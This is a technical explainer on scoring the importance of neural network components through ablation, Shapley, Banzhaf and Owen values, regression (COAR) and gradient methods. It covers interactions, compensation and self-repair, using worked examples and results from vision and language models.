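The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. For a network that starts with no blocks and has them restored one at a time, a block's score is the change in output when it is restored, averaged over all possible orders.

| Order of arrival | Credit to block 1 | Credit to block 2 | Credit to block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
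| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 |

Every row adds up to 6, so the scores do too. With $n$ blocks, the same average can be written as a sum over the sets $S$ of blocks that might already be present when block $i$ arrives:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

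*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that make this division attractive. The scores add up to the total, components with identical effects get identical scores, a component with no effect gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two outputs are the sums of the separate scores. No other method has all four.

### Fitting a line to random ablations

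COAR treats the problem as one of prediction. For one image, Shah and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Pick a random set of components of a fixed size, such as 5% of the total, and set their weights to zero.
2. Run the ablated network on the image and record the margin.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times with new random sets.
4. Code each run as a row of ones (intact) and zeros (ablated), and use least squares to find the constant $b$ and scores $w_i$ that best predict the margins.

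Three blocks have only eight possible subsets, so an analyst can fit the line to all of them. Each score is then the average output with the block present minus the average output without it. The four outputs with block 1 present are 2, 5, 2 and 6, which average 3.75. The four without it are 0, 1, 0 and 3, which average 1. Block 1 therefore scores 2.75, and the same calculation gives 2.75 for block 2 and 0.75 for block 3.

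Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) prove in *Kernel Banzhaf* that a linear fit over all subsets always gives these averages. The averages are called Banzhaf values, an alternative to Shapley values that gives every subset equal weight.

With a fitted constant of −0.75, the linear model predicts 5.5 for the intact network instead of 6, and 2 for block 2 alone instead of 1. No choice of constant and scores could match all eight outputs, because each block's effect depends on which other blocks are present. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs is still 0.96.

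### Why the scores differ

The estimators disagree because they measure a block's effect at different levels of damage to the rest of the network. Suppose each of the other blocks survives independently with probability $p$. The average effect of restoring a block is then

- $2 + 2p - p^2$ for block 1,
- $1 + 4p - p^2$ for block 2,
- $2p - p^2$ for block 3.

| Condition of the other blocks | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
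|---|---|---|---|
| All present, $p = 1$ (leave-one-out) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Each missing 10% of the time, $p = 0.9$ | 2.99 | 3.79 | 0.99 |
| Each missing half the time, $p = 0.5$ (linear fit over all subsets) | 2.75 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Average over all $p$ from 0 to 1 (Shapley) | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 |

The second row approximates what COAR measures when it ablates a tenth of the components. COAR ablates an exact fraction instead of deciding separately for each component, but this makes little difference when there are thousands of components. Because so few are missing, COAR's scores describe a network close to the intact one. The Shapley value also covers networks with nearly all components ablated.

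Block 2 is therefore more important than block 1 if importance means how much removing a single block harms the intact network. If the aim is to divide the whole output among the blocks, the two should get equal shares. A linear fit is the natural choice for predicting the effects of untested ablations, provided the analyst fits it to ablations of about the same size.

None of these scores measures how a network trained without the block would perform, and the difference can be large. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) compared deleting blocks from trained networks with training without them, using convolutional networks that label simulated genetic sequences. Deleting the blocks that give the network its long range reduced accuracy by 0.3511, but training the same design without them reduced it by only 0.0423. The deleted blocks also contained normalisation layers that pool information along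 the whole sequence. A network trained without the blocks got most of that context from its other normalisation layers.

### How cost grows with the number of units

Leave-one-out takes one run per component, plus one for the intact network. Computing exact Shapley values or fitting a linear model over all subsets of the $n$ components takes $2^n$ runs, and both methods can use the same runs. The table gives the number of runs for one image.

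| Units | Number | Leave-one-out | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 blocks | 8 | 9 | 256 |
| ViT-B/16 encoder layers | 12 | 13 | 4,096 |
| ResNet-50 blocks | 16 | 17 | 65,536 |
| ViT-B/16 sublayers | 24 | 25 | 16,777,216 |
| ResNet-50 filters | 22,720 | 22,721 | a number with 6,840 digits |
| ViT-B/16 weight-matrix rows | 82,944 | 82,945 | a number with 24,969 digits |

Exact scores are feasible for whole blocks and layers. Shah and colleagues used 100,000 ablated networks to estimate scores for the filters of ResNet-50. Exact scores for its sixteen blocks would take about two thirds as many runs. Splitting each encoder layer into attention and MLP raises the number of subsets to almost 17 million per image, which is too many for most purposes. Scores for filters and neurons can only be estimated by sampling.

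Sampling takes far fewer than $2^n$ runs. Liu and colleagues show that regression can estimate Banzhaf values to a given accuracy with roughly $n \log n$ runs, though the error also depends on how close the function is to additive. With $20n$ runs, the median squared error of their estimator (relative to the size of the true values) was at most 0.0012 on eight datasets, compared with 0.0019 to 0.0173 for plain random sampling.

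Those tests scored the input features of predictive models, at most 241 at a time. At the same number of runs per feature, scoring ResNet-50's filters would take 454,400 runs. The method also removes half the features on average, and a trained ResNet missing half its filters would probably be useless as a classifier, which is a good reason for COAR to ablate only a small fraction of them at a time.

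### How well COAR predicts new ablations

Shah and colleagues ablated 5% or 10% of components at random, a fraction they chose by checking how much ablation harmed each network. Ablating 15% significantly reduced accuracy in the ResNets but not in the Vision Transformer, while ablating 1% barely changed the networks' behavior.

The scores were tested by ablating new random sets of components, measuring the correlation between predicted and actual margins for each image, and averaging the correlations over images.

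| Network | Components | Ablated in each run | Number of runs | Average correlation on new ablations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 10%, about 231 | 50,000 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 | 5%, or 1,136 | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 82,944 | 5%, about 4,147 | 200,000 | shown only in a chart; higher than every baseline |

For the last network, the nearest figures in the text are for related models. The correlation was 0.65 for a smaller Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-10, and close to 0.7 for a ViT-B/16 from the image-and-text model CLIP with 3% of its components ablated. In language models with 2.5% of components ablated, it was 0.85 for GPT-2 and 0.66 for Phi-2.

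Shah and colleagues compared COAR with four other methods:

- **Leave-one-out** ablates each component separately. (Their formula subtracts the intact output from the ablated one, which is the wrong sign for scores that add up to the margin. This is presumably a slip in the write-up.)
- **Gradient-times-parameter** estimates the leave-one-out effect without running the ablation. It multiplies the output's sensitivity to the component's weights by the change that ablation would make to them.
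- **Neuron conductance** adapts integrated gradients, a method for scoring pixels, to measure how much of the input's influence flows through each component.
- **Internal influence** applies integrated gradients directly to a layer's activations.

COAR outperformed all four baselines in every setup and at every ablation size. The best baseline on ResNet-50 was leave-one-out, with a correlation of 0.34. Neuron conductance and internal influence had low correlations in all three setups, though they were designed to measure importance rather than predict the effects of ablations.

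A correlation of 0.65 means that the scores explain about 42% of the variation in margin between random ablations, compared with 12% for leave-one-out. That is good for such a simple formula, but it leaves more than half the variation unexplained. Correlation also ignores errors of scale. Predictions that were all double the true values would still correlate perfectly with them, but an analyst relying on the predictions would misjudge how many filters to ablate to correct an error.

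Predictions are most accurate for ablations of the size used in fitting. On ResNet-18, the correlation fell from 0.74 with 10% of the filters ablated to 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%. On ResNet-50, scores fitted at 5% were more accurate for small ablations than scores fitted at 10%, but less accurate for large ones.

Estimating the scores takes considerable compute, because every image needs its own forward pass through every ablated network. Scoring 1,000 images on ResNet-50 takes 100 million passes, plus a separate regression for each image. Shah and colleagues ran this in half precision on a cluster of machines with nine A100 or V100 GPUs each, but they don't report a total running time.

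Fewer runs may be enough. On ResNet-18, using a fifth of the runs lowered the correlation only from 0.70 (the main results report 0.74) to 0.65. On ResNet-50, COAR still beat leave-one-out with 20,000 runs, a fifth of its full number and fewer than the 22,721 that leave-one-out requires. But 20,000 measurements can't determine 22,720 scores by least squares alone, so those scores must depend partly on which of the equally good fits the solver returns.

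### Why the recipe changes for blocks

A tenth of twelve encoder layers is 1.2, so each COAR run would delete one layer. At 5%, the number is 0.6, which becomes one or zero depending on the rounding. Deleting one layer at a time gives only twelve different ablated networks, so 50,000 runs would provide no more information than twelve.

Twelve measurements also can't determine thirteen unknowns, the twelve scores and the constant. An analyst could add 1 to every score and subtract 11 from the constant without changing any prediction. The ranking would be correct, but the signs of the scores would be arbitrary, so they couldn't show which layers lower the margin. Adding the intact network's output as a thirteenth measurement fixes this, but the fitted scores then equal the leave-one-out scores. To learn anything more, the analyst has to delete several layers at once.

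Deleting several layers changes a model much more than COAR's filter ablations do. Ablating 5% of ResNet-50's filters removes about 70 from each block on average, whereas deleting a block removes all of its filters. Viespoli and Nanni's ViT-Base could barely classify images after four of its layers were deleted.

This weakens the case for computing exact scores over all subsets. Of the 4,096 subsets of twelve layers, 3,797 (93%) lack at least four layers. For a model as fragile as that ViT-Base, a linear fit over all subsets would mostly describe networks that no longer work. The Shapley value has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it gives a quarter of its weight to comparisons in which at most two other layers are missing, while the linear fit gives them 3%.

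A more sensible design would remove at most three layers at a time. This gives 299 subsets, including the intact network, so an analyst can run them all, fit the scores on some and test the predictions on the rest. If the predictions are poor, 299 runs are also enough to fit a separate term for each of the 66 pairs of layers.

The test is essential because COAR's accuracy on filters is weak evidence of its accuracy on blocks. Twelve scores are easier to estimate than 22,720, but deleting a block changes the input of every later layer so much that adding up separate effects may work badly. Halving a block's update instead of deleting it would make the change smaller. When Shah and colleagues halved the activations of ResNet-18's filters, the correlation stayed above 0.75 for most fractions between 1% and 40%, and the resulting scores also predicted the effects of full ablation. Scores from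 halving whole blocks may not predict the effects of deleting them.

### Shapley scores for layers, experts and filters

Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, estimated Shapley values for whole sublayers in three language models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. Each attention or feed-forward sublayer was one player, and the output was accuracy on a task. (In Mixtral, the feed-forward sublayer consists of eight alternative networks, or experts, and the model uses two of them for each token.)

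Mixtral has 64 sublayers, far too many to evaluate every subset. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi therefore removed only runs of consecutive sublayers, at most four at a time, reasoning that neighbours interact most. By their formula, this takes 248 evaluations instead of $2^{64}$. They argue that leaving out heavily damaged networks inflates the scores but preserves their order. This is plausible if every sublayer contributes equally little to a broken network, but they acknowledge that their sampling may introduce bias.

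The three highest-scoring sublayers accounted for 29% of the total score in Llama3-8B, 37% in Llama3-70B and 37.5% in Mixtral, and nearly all of the most important sublayers were at the very start of the network. Removing one sublayer at a time led to the same conclusion. In Llama3-8B, removing an important sublayer reduced accuracy by 29.3% on average, compared with 1.6% for the others. Some agreement between the two methods is expected, because Shapley values based on at most four removals are close to leave-one-out scores by design.

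Dixit and colleagues used random orderings to score smaller units: neurons in networks that recognize handwritten digits, all 256 experts in Mixtral, and 1,987 filters in a network that generates faces. For each ordering, they removed units one by one from the full network, which gave one credit for every unit. For the face generator, they recorded a separate score for every pixel. This took no extra runs because each run produces the whole image.

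The Mixtral analysis used 1,000 orderings and took just under nine days on one A100 GPU, even with the model's weights compressed to 4 bits. If every step in an ordering needs its own evaluation, the analysis required 256,000 evaluations at about three seconds each, and 1,000 orderings of ResNet-50's filters would require 22.7 million.

To check the estimates, Dixit and colleagues removed experts from Mixtral and tested it on school mathematics problems, about 65% of which it originally solved. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy by 14%. Removing a single top expert lowered it about as much, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. The estimates clearly separate important experts from unimportant ones, but this test can't show whether the scores in the middle of the ranking are accurate.

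### Cheaper scores for fine units

Gradients avoid a separate run for each component. According to the 2025 overview by Zhang, Han and colleagues, the usual gradient-based methods need two forward passes and one backward pass to score every component. This saves a lot of computation when there are 82,944 components, but the scores only estimate the effects of ablation. In tests by Shah and colleagues, such estimates predicted those effects less accurately than COAR did.

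*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for language models that needs only one forward and one backward pass. The method starts with the direction in the final residual stream that raises the score of the chosen word. It then works backwards through the layers, using linear approximations of attention and the MLP to calculate which direction at each earlier point would have the same effect. A component's score is the extent to which its output points in that direction. Because the calculation passes through the later layers, the score includes the component's effects on them as well as its direct effect on the output.

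Jantsch and colleagues compared these scores with activation patching, which replaces each component's activation and reruns the model. Across the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 heads appeared in both top 20s. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, mostly because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was largely noise.

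Jantsch and colleagues report that their method ran three times as fast as patching on short texts and more than forty times as fast on long ones. The number of heads and neurons does not change with the length of the text, so these timings may mostly reflect the time taken to score input words. When they removed and restored the top-ranked components, their method was clearly the best on factual questions, but on the name-completion task it did slightly worse overall than ranking attention heads by the size of their activations. They warn that linear approximations may fail where components interact strongly, and that their method can miss components that work by suppressing wrong answers.

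Gradient-based shortcuts offer little for whole blocks. A gradient describes how the output responds to a small change, but deleting a block is a large change. Directly measuring the effect of deleting each block individually in ResNet-50 takes only seventeen runs.

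## Why a block's score is not the sum of its neurons' scores

For some kinds of score, an analyst who has scored ResNet-50's 22,720 filters can get the exact scores of its sixteen blocks by adding up the filter scores in each block. These methods divide a total, such as the network's output, among the components, so the shares of a block's neurons add up to the block's share. In contrast, ablation compares damaged networks with the intact one, and removing a whole block can do much more or much less harm than the sum of the effects of removing its neurons one at a time.

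### Scores that divide a total

A component's direct effect is what it adds to the output through the residual stream while all later components stay fixed. A Vision Transformer's classifier uses only the class token, which is the sum of everything the layers have added to it. The final layer normalisation rescales this sum, but if we hold the scale at its value in the intact network, the margin depends linearly on the sum. Let $d$ be the direction in the stream that raises the margin. An MLP adds $\sum_j h_j u_j + b$ to the class token, where $h_j$ is the activation of hidden unit $j$, $u_j$ is the vector that the unit adds per unit of activation, and $b$ is a constant. The MLP's direct effect is then

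$$d\cdot\Big(\sum_j h_j u_j + b\Big) = \sum_j h_j\,(d\cdot u_j) + d\cdot b$$

Each term of the sum on the right is one hidden unit's direct effect. The 3,072 unit scores add up to the MLP's score when combined with the constant, which belongs to the MLP but to no single unit. However, a direct effect leaves out a component's influence through later components. Early layers mostly change the patch tokens, which have no direct route to the classifier, so these layers' direct effects can be near zero even if later layers depend on them.

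*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) extends this division backwards through language models. The method divides the credit that reaches an MLP among its neurons, in proportion to what each neuron supplied to the MLP's output, and then passes each share on to the earlier components that activated the neuron. The shares can become very large when positive and negative terms nearly cancel. If two neurons supply 5.0 and −4.9, a credit of 1 splits into 50 and −49. The method prevents this by setting a minimum size for the denominator, so the shares add up to the original credit only approximately. The paper also reports that components in the first layer of GPT-2-small received high credit whether or not the prompt contained the task under study, so a large share of the total does not necessarily mean that a component matters for the task.

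Integrated gradients also produce scores that add up, provided the analyst adds the right ones. The method changes the input gradually from a blank baseline to the real image and records how much of the output's change passes through each neuron:

$$s_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{dt}\,dt$$

By the chain rule, the scores of all the filters in one layer of a residual block add up to the score of the block's update. But a ResNet-50 block has three layers in series, and the same influence passes through each of them. Adding up the scores of all 3,072 filters in block 14 would therefore count the block three times.

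Scores for individual parameters avoid this problem. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, follow a network through its training. Each training step changes every parameter slightly, and the resulting change in the output is a sum with one term per parameter. Adding these terms over all the steps gives

$$f_{\text{final}}(x) = f_{\text{initial}}(x) + \sum_{i} s_i(x)$$

where $s_i(x)$ is the change in the output for image $x$ that came from training parameter $i$. Every parameter belongs to exactly one layer and one block, so a block's score is the sum of its parameters' scores. The identity is exact in theory, but computing it requires a numerical approximation to the path between successive steps. With 10 points per step, the sum reproduced 99.7% of the decisions of a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-2, but only 74.8% of those of a Transformer trained on modular addition. With 100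 points it reproduced all of them for both models.

These scores explain how training produced an output, not what would happen without the block. Eichin and colleagues also tested them by ablation. They kept only the highest-ranked parameters of a small convolutional network and set the rest to zero. Between 70% and 99% sparsity, accuracy was comparable to that of an established pruning method that retrains the network. To rank components over many images, they define an "accumulated importance", which takes the absolute value of the summed score for each image before adding over images. A block's accumulated importance therefore need not equal the sum of its parameters' importances. If two parameters score +5 and −5 on a single image, each has an importance of 5, but a block containing only those two has an importance of 0.

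### What ablation does instead

Let $N$ be the full set of neurons, $v(S)$ the output when only the neurons in $S$ survive, and $B$ the neurons of one block. Leave-one-out gives the block the score

$$s(B) = v(N) - v(N \setminus B)$$

while adding up the scores of its neurons gives

$$\sum_{j \in B} \big[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{j\})\big]$$

The second formula measures every neuron with all the others in place. Removing the block takes away the others too. The difference, $s(B)$ minus the sum, is the interaction within the block. Three blocks with two neurons each show what can happen:

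| Case | Output | Score of neuron 1 | Score of neuron 2 | Sum | Score of the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 1 if either neuron survives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dependence | 1 only if both survive | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cancellation | Neuron 1 adds 5, neuron 2 subtracts 5 | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Redundancy and dependence distort the sum of neuron scores just as they distort leave-one-out scores for whole blocks. When two strong neurons cancel, the scores do add up to the block's score, but the block's score does not show that the block contains these neurons or that removing one of them would raise the margin by 5.

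A block's score can equal the sum of its neurons' scores even when the neurons interact. For example, a block with one redundant pair of neurons and one dependent pair has neuron scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1. These add up to 2, which is also the score for removing the whole block.

The filters in a ResNet block depend on one another, because those in the second layer take the first layer's output as input. Removing all the filters in any one layer disables the branch, apart from the constants that normalisation adds. If each of the block's three layers were ablated separately, their scores would therefore add up to about three times the block's score. The hidden units in a Transformer's MLP, by contrast, operate in parallel, so removing two of them subtracts exactly the sum of their output vectors from the MLP's update to the residual stream. Any interaction between them arises later, in the normalisation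 and layers that process the stream.

COAR, the regression method of Shah and colleagues, fits its scores to networks with several components missing, but this hardly helps with redundancy. If 5% of the neurons are missing in each run, a neuron in a redundant pair makes a difference only when its partner is also missing. Each neuron therefore scores 0.05 and the pair totals 0.1, although removing both has an effect of 1. Two dependent neurons score 0.95 each and total 1.9, although their joint effect is also 1. An analyst with COAR scores for ResNet-50 can measure the discrepancy by deleting each of the sixteen blocks and comparing the effect with the sum of the block's filter scores, which takes only sixteen more runs per image.

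### Shapley values depend on the grouping

Shapley scores always add up to the total output, so it may seem that they must also agree between neurons and blocks. They don't. Suppose block A contains neurons $a_1$ and $a_2$ and block B contains one neuron, $b$. The output is 1 if $b$ survives together with at least one of $a_1$ and $a_2$, and 0 otherwise. When an analyst restores the neurons one at a time, the credit goes to whichever neuron turns the output on:

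| Order of arrival | Neuron that gets the credit | Are $a_1$ and $a_2$ next to each other? |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1, a_2, b$ | $b$ | yes |
| $a_2, a_1, b$ | $b$ | yes |
| $a_1, b, a_2$ | $b$ | no |
| $a_2, b, a_1$ | $b$ | no |
| $b, a_1, a_2$ | $a_1$ | yes |
| $b, a_2, a_1$ | $a_2$ | yes |

Averaged over the six orders, $a_1$ and $a_2$ get 1/6 each and $b$ gets 2/3, so block A's neurons total 1/3. If the analyst restores whole blocks, there are only two orders, and the block restored last gets the credit, so A and B score 1/2 each. Block B is the same single neuron in both analyses, but its score falls from 2/3 to 1/2 because A is now treated as one unit instead of two.

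The cause is easier to see when we write the output as a polynomial, with each variable equal to 1 if the neuron survives and 0 if not:

$$v = a_1 b + a_2 b - a_1 a_2 b$$

The Shapley value divides each term's coefficient equally among the neurons in it when neurons are scored individually, and equally among the blocks when whole blocks are scored. The terms $a_1b$ and $a_2b$ contain one neuron from each block, so they split in half either way. The last term contains two neurons from A and one from B. When neurons are scored individually, A's two neurons together receive two thirds of the −1 instead of half, which lowers A's total by 1/6. In general, the two methods give the same block totals for interactions inside one block or between pairs of neurons, but different totals for interactions that involve unequal numbers of neurons from different blocks. This matters for ResNet-50, whose blocks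 differ greatly in size.

*groupShapley* (2021), a method for scoring groups of input features, also distinguishes scoring groups as players from adding up individual scores afterwards, which it calls "post-grouped Shapley". It notes that the two generally give different results, and that post-grouped Shapley requires computing every individual score, which is the computationally demanding part. Neither result is a mistake, because each grouping has its own fair division. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) shows that, once the groups are fixed, exactly one division satisfies the usual conditions.

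The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, restores agreement by allowing only orders in which the neurons of a block arrive together. In the example this leaves the four orders marked "yes". Neuron $b$ gets the credit in two of them, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ in one each, so their scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Block A now has a total of 1/2, as it does when scored whole. For neuron $i$ in block $B_k$, with $m$ blocks in all and $n_k$ neurons in $B_k$, the formula is

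$$\sum_{R}\sum_{S}\frac{|R|!\,(m-|R|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|S|!\,(n_k-|S|-1)!}{n_k!}\,\big[v(Q_R \cup S \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_R \cup S)\big]$$

Here $R$ runs over sets of other blocks and $S$ over sets of other neurons in $B_k$. In the notation of *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025), $Q_R$ is the set of all neurons in the blocks of $R$. Each of the other blocks is therefore either complete or absent, and only neuron $i$'s own block can be partly present. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes this as a two-step process, which amounts to dividing the output among the blocks and then dividing each block's share among its neurons.

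Game theorists call agreement between the two levels the quotient game property. *On egalitarian values for cooperative games with a priori unions* (2024) defines it as requiring members' scores to add up to what their group would receive if the groups were the only players. One of the alternative rules the paper examines lacks this property, and the paper suggests that this may be why the rule behaves badly in the worked example.

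The Owen value makes neurons' scores sum to their block's score, but it can give different scores to two neurons with identical roles. Suppose the output is 1 whenever at least two of three neurons survive, and 0 otherwise. The three neurons are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the first two form one block and the third forms another, the first block can produce the output alone and the second never adds anything to it. The Owen values are then 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Someone who wants to know which neurons matter might find that zero hard to accept, because it results only from how the architecture happens to group the neurons.

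An analyst can estimate Owen values by putting the blocks in random order and shuffling the neurons within each block. To score only the 3,072 filters of block 14, the analyst would start from a random set of other blocks and restore those filters one by one. This takes 3,073 runs per ordering, compared with 22,721 for all the filters. However, many of these runs would start from a network with most of its blocks missing, a weakness the Owen value shares with any Shapley value for blocks.

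### Adding up signed scores in a diffusion model

In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) add up component scores by block in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a Transformer that generates images by removing noise in 28 steps. They trained a language model to answer questions about the final image from the generator's internal activations. They generated pairs of images from prompts that differed in one attribute, such as a red or a blue door. Each component's score estimates how far the answer moves from "blue" towards "red" when the component's output in one generation is replaced by its output in the other. The estimate is the change in the component's output multiplied by an averaged gradient.

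They scored 1,375 components in the first 21 blocks: the attention heads (split by whether the head draws on image or text tokens), the attention biases and the MLPs. An appendix gives each block's share of the total positive score. Block 14 had the largest share for door colour at all three steps they analysed. For the style of the whole image and for colour saturation, block 0's share grew during generation and exceeded block 14's by step 21.

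A block's share of the positive total can be misleading when positive and negative scores within the block cancel, as in the cancellation example. Suppose one block has two components that score +10 and −9, and another has a single component that scores +3. Counting only positive scores, the first block has 77% of the total and the second 23%. With the signs kept, the first block contributes 1 and the second 3, so the ranking reverses. If the analyst instead sums the signed scores within each block and then drops the negative blocks, the remaining blocks are ranked correctly, but the chart omits blocks that work against the attribute. The description in the appendix fits either calculation. The omitted negative scores matter most for repairing errors, because the components that have them are the candidates for removal.

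The shares also do not divide up a fixed quantity. Heads in the same attention layer add their outputs to the stream at the same point and so have the same gradient, so their scores add up exactly to the layer's score. Adding scores across layers double-counts some effects, because an early component's score already includes its influence on later components, whose changes are also scored. Yamamoto and colleagues showed that high-scoring components matter, since swapping the outputs of the top four changed the attribute in 56% of cases, against 7.5% for random components. But these swaps tested individual components, not the block totals.

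### Direct effects, total effects and compensation

Whole blocks also interact, because later blocks may compensate for the loss of a deleted one. The total effect of an ablation includes these responses but the direct effect does not, so the difference between the two measures the compensation.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared total and direct effects in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer with its output on other prompts and measured the change in the logit of the model's preferred answer. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because losing a layer should also disrupt whatever depends on it.

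Two responses caused this. When one attention layer was removed, a later attention layer increased its contribution, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, also lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the answer was missing. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model had never trained with randomly missing layers, so such training can't explain these responses.

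An example with invented numbers shows how each kind of response distorts block scores. In each of two networks, block 5 adds 4 to the margin. In the first, block 9 subtracts a quarter of whatever block 5 adds. In the second, block 9 adds 3 if block 5 is missing and otherwise does nothing.

| | Block 9 subtracts a quarter | Block 9 is a dormant backup |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of the intact network | 3 | 4 |
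| Direct effect of block 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Score of block 5 when deleted | 3 | 1 |
| Score of block 9 when deleted | −1 | 0 |
| Sum of the two scores | 2 | 1 |
| Effect of deleting both | 3 | 4 |

In both networks, the two scores add up to less than the joint effect. But the subtracting block has a negative score in the intact network, so an analyst can find it without joint ablation, whereas the dormant backup looks irrelevant until block 5 is ablated.

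Researchers disagree about which of these is more common. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads in several families of language models on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but its size varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. They concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain self-repair.

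One mechanism they identified needs no later block at all. The final layer normalisation divides the stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a component that points in the same direction as the rest of the stream shortens the stream, so the factor falls to $S'$ and everything that remains gets larger. The logit changes by

$$\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

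where $\Delta DE$ is the change in the component's direct effect. With a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. Vision Transformers also normalise the stream before the classifier, so even the last layer's ablation score can differ from its direct effect. A ResNet has no such step at the end.

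Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation does have a single explanation. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, they weakened the signal in steps. Let $\lambda$ be 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it has the value for the opposite verdict. The contribution of a later neuron $r$ then followed a straight line:

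$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

A neuron that switched on only when the signal was lost would show a bend in its response. Of 81 later directions in the models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 directions counterweights, because they already oppose the core in the intact model and oppose it less as the signal weakens. Straight lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the responses at two values in between, with $R^2$ from 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Rescaling by normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response.

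This is good evidence for counterweights, but it doesn't show that dormant backups are rare. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, which favours components already involved in the verdict. Even in GPT-2-small's name-completion task, which has eight known backup heads, only seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the line. An analyst scoring blocks should therefore check negative scores for signs of compensation, and still delete pairs of blocks to find the backups that single-block scores miss.

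### Tests on vision models

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested combinations of blocks in MambaVision, an image classifier. Its last two stages contain two types of block. One type moves information between image positions with attention, and the other uses Mamba, a method that scans the positions in sequence. They replaced the output of the attention or Mamba step with its average and left the MLPs intact. The smallest version, MambaVision-T, has six blocks of each type. The table gives the loss of ImageNet accuracy in percentage points.

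| Blocks ablated | Sum of six single losses | Loss with all six ablated | Loss with shuffled changes to all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 1.06 | 3.90 | 1.80 |
| Attention | 2.96 | 20.58 | 7.81 |

Single scores understated the attention blocks' importance by a factor of seven. Across three model sizes, the factor ranged from 3.7 to 8.4.

The last column is a control. An ablation changes the residual stream, and several changes in the same direction can add up to a large disturbance whatever the blocks compute. Kousar and Zia made changes of the same size at the same places but shuffled their channels, using one shuffle per stage so that the changes from different blocks still lined up. These shuffled changes also did more damage together than separately, but much less than the real ablations. Most of the extra damage must therefore come from losing what the blocks compute.

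Accuracy is an awkward measure for this purpose, though, because it changes only when the margin crosses zero. If an image has a margin of 3 and two blocks each contribute 2, removing either block leaves the answer correct and removing both makes it wrong, even though their effects on the margin add exactly. The shuffled control accounts for some of this, but the factor of seven may not hold for scores based on the margin.

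Among all 66 pairs of blocks in MambaVision-T, nine had a significant interaction. In each of these pairs, the blocks were of the same type, and removing both did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Seven of the nine pairs were adjacent. Kousar and Zia repeated the test on the four strongest pairs, using shuffled changes that pointed in the same direction, and the real ablation did significantly more damage than the shuffled changes for only one pair. For most pairs, the interaction may show only that two disturbances in the same direction are worse than one. Kousar and Zia conclude that the natural unit of attribution in this model is a group of blocks of one type, which resembles the case for using phases of similar layers in a Vision Transformer.

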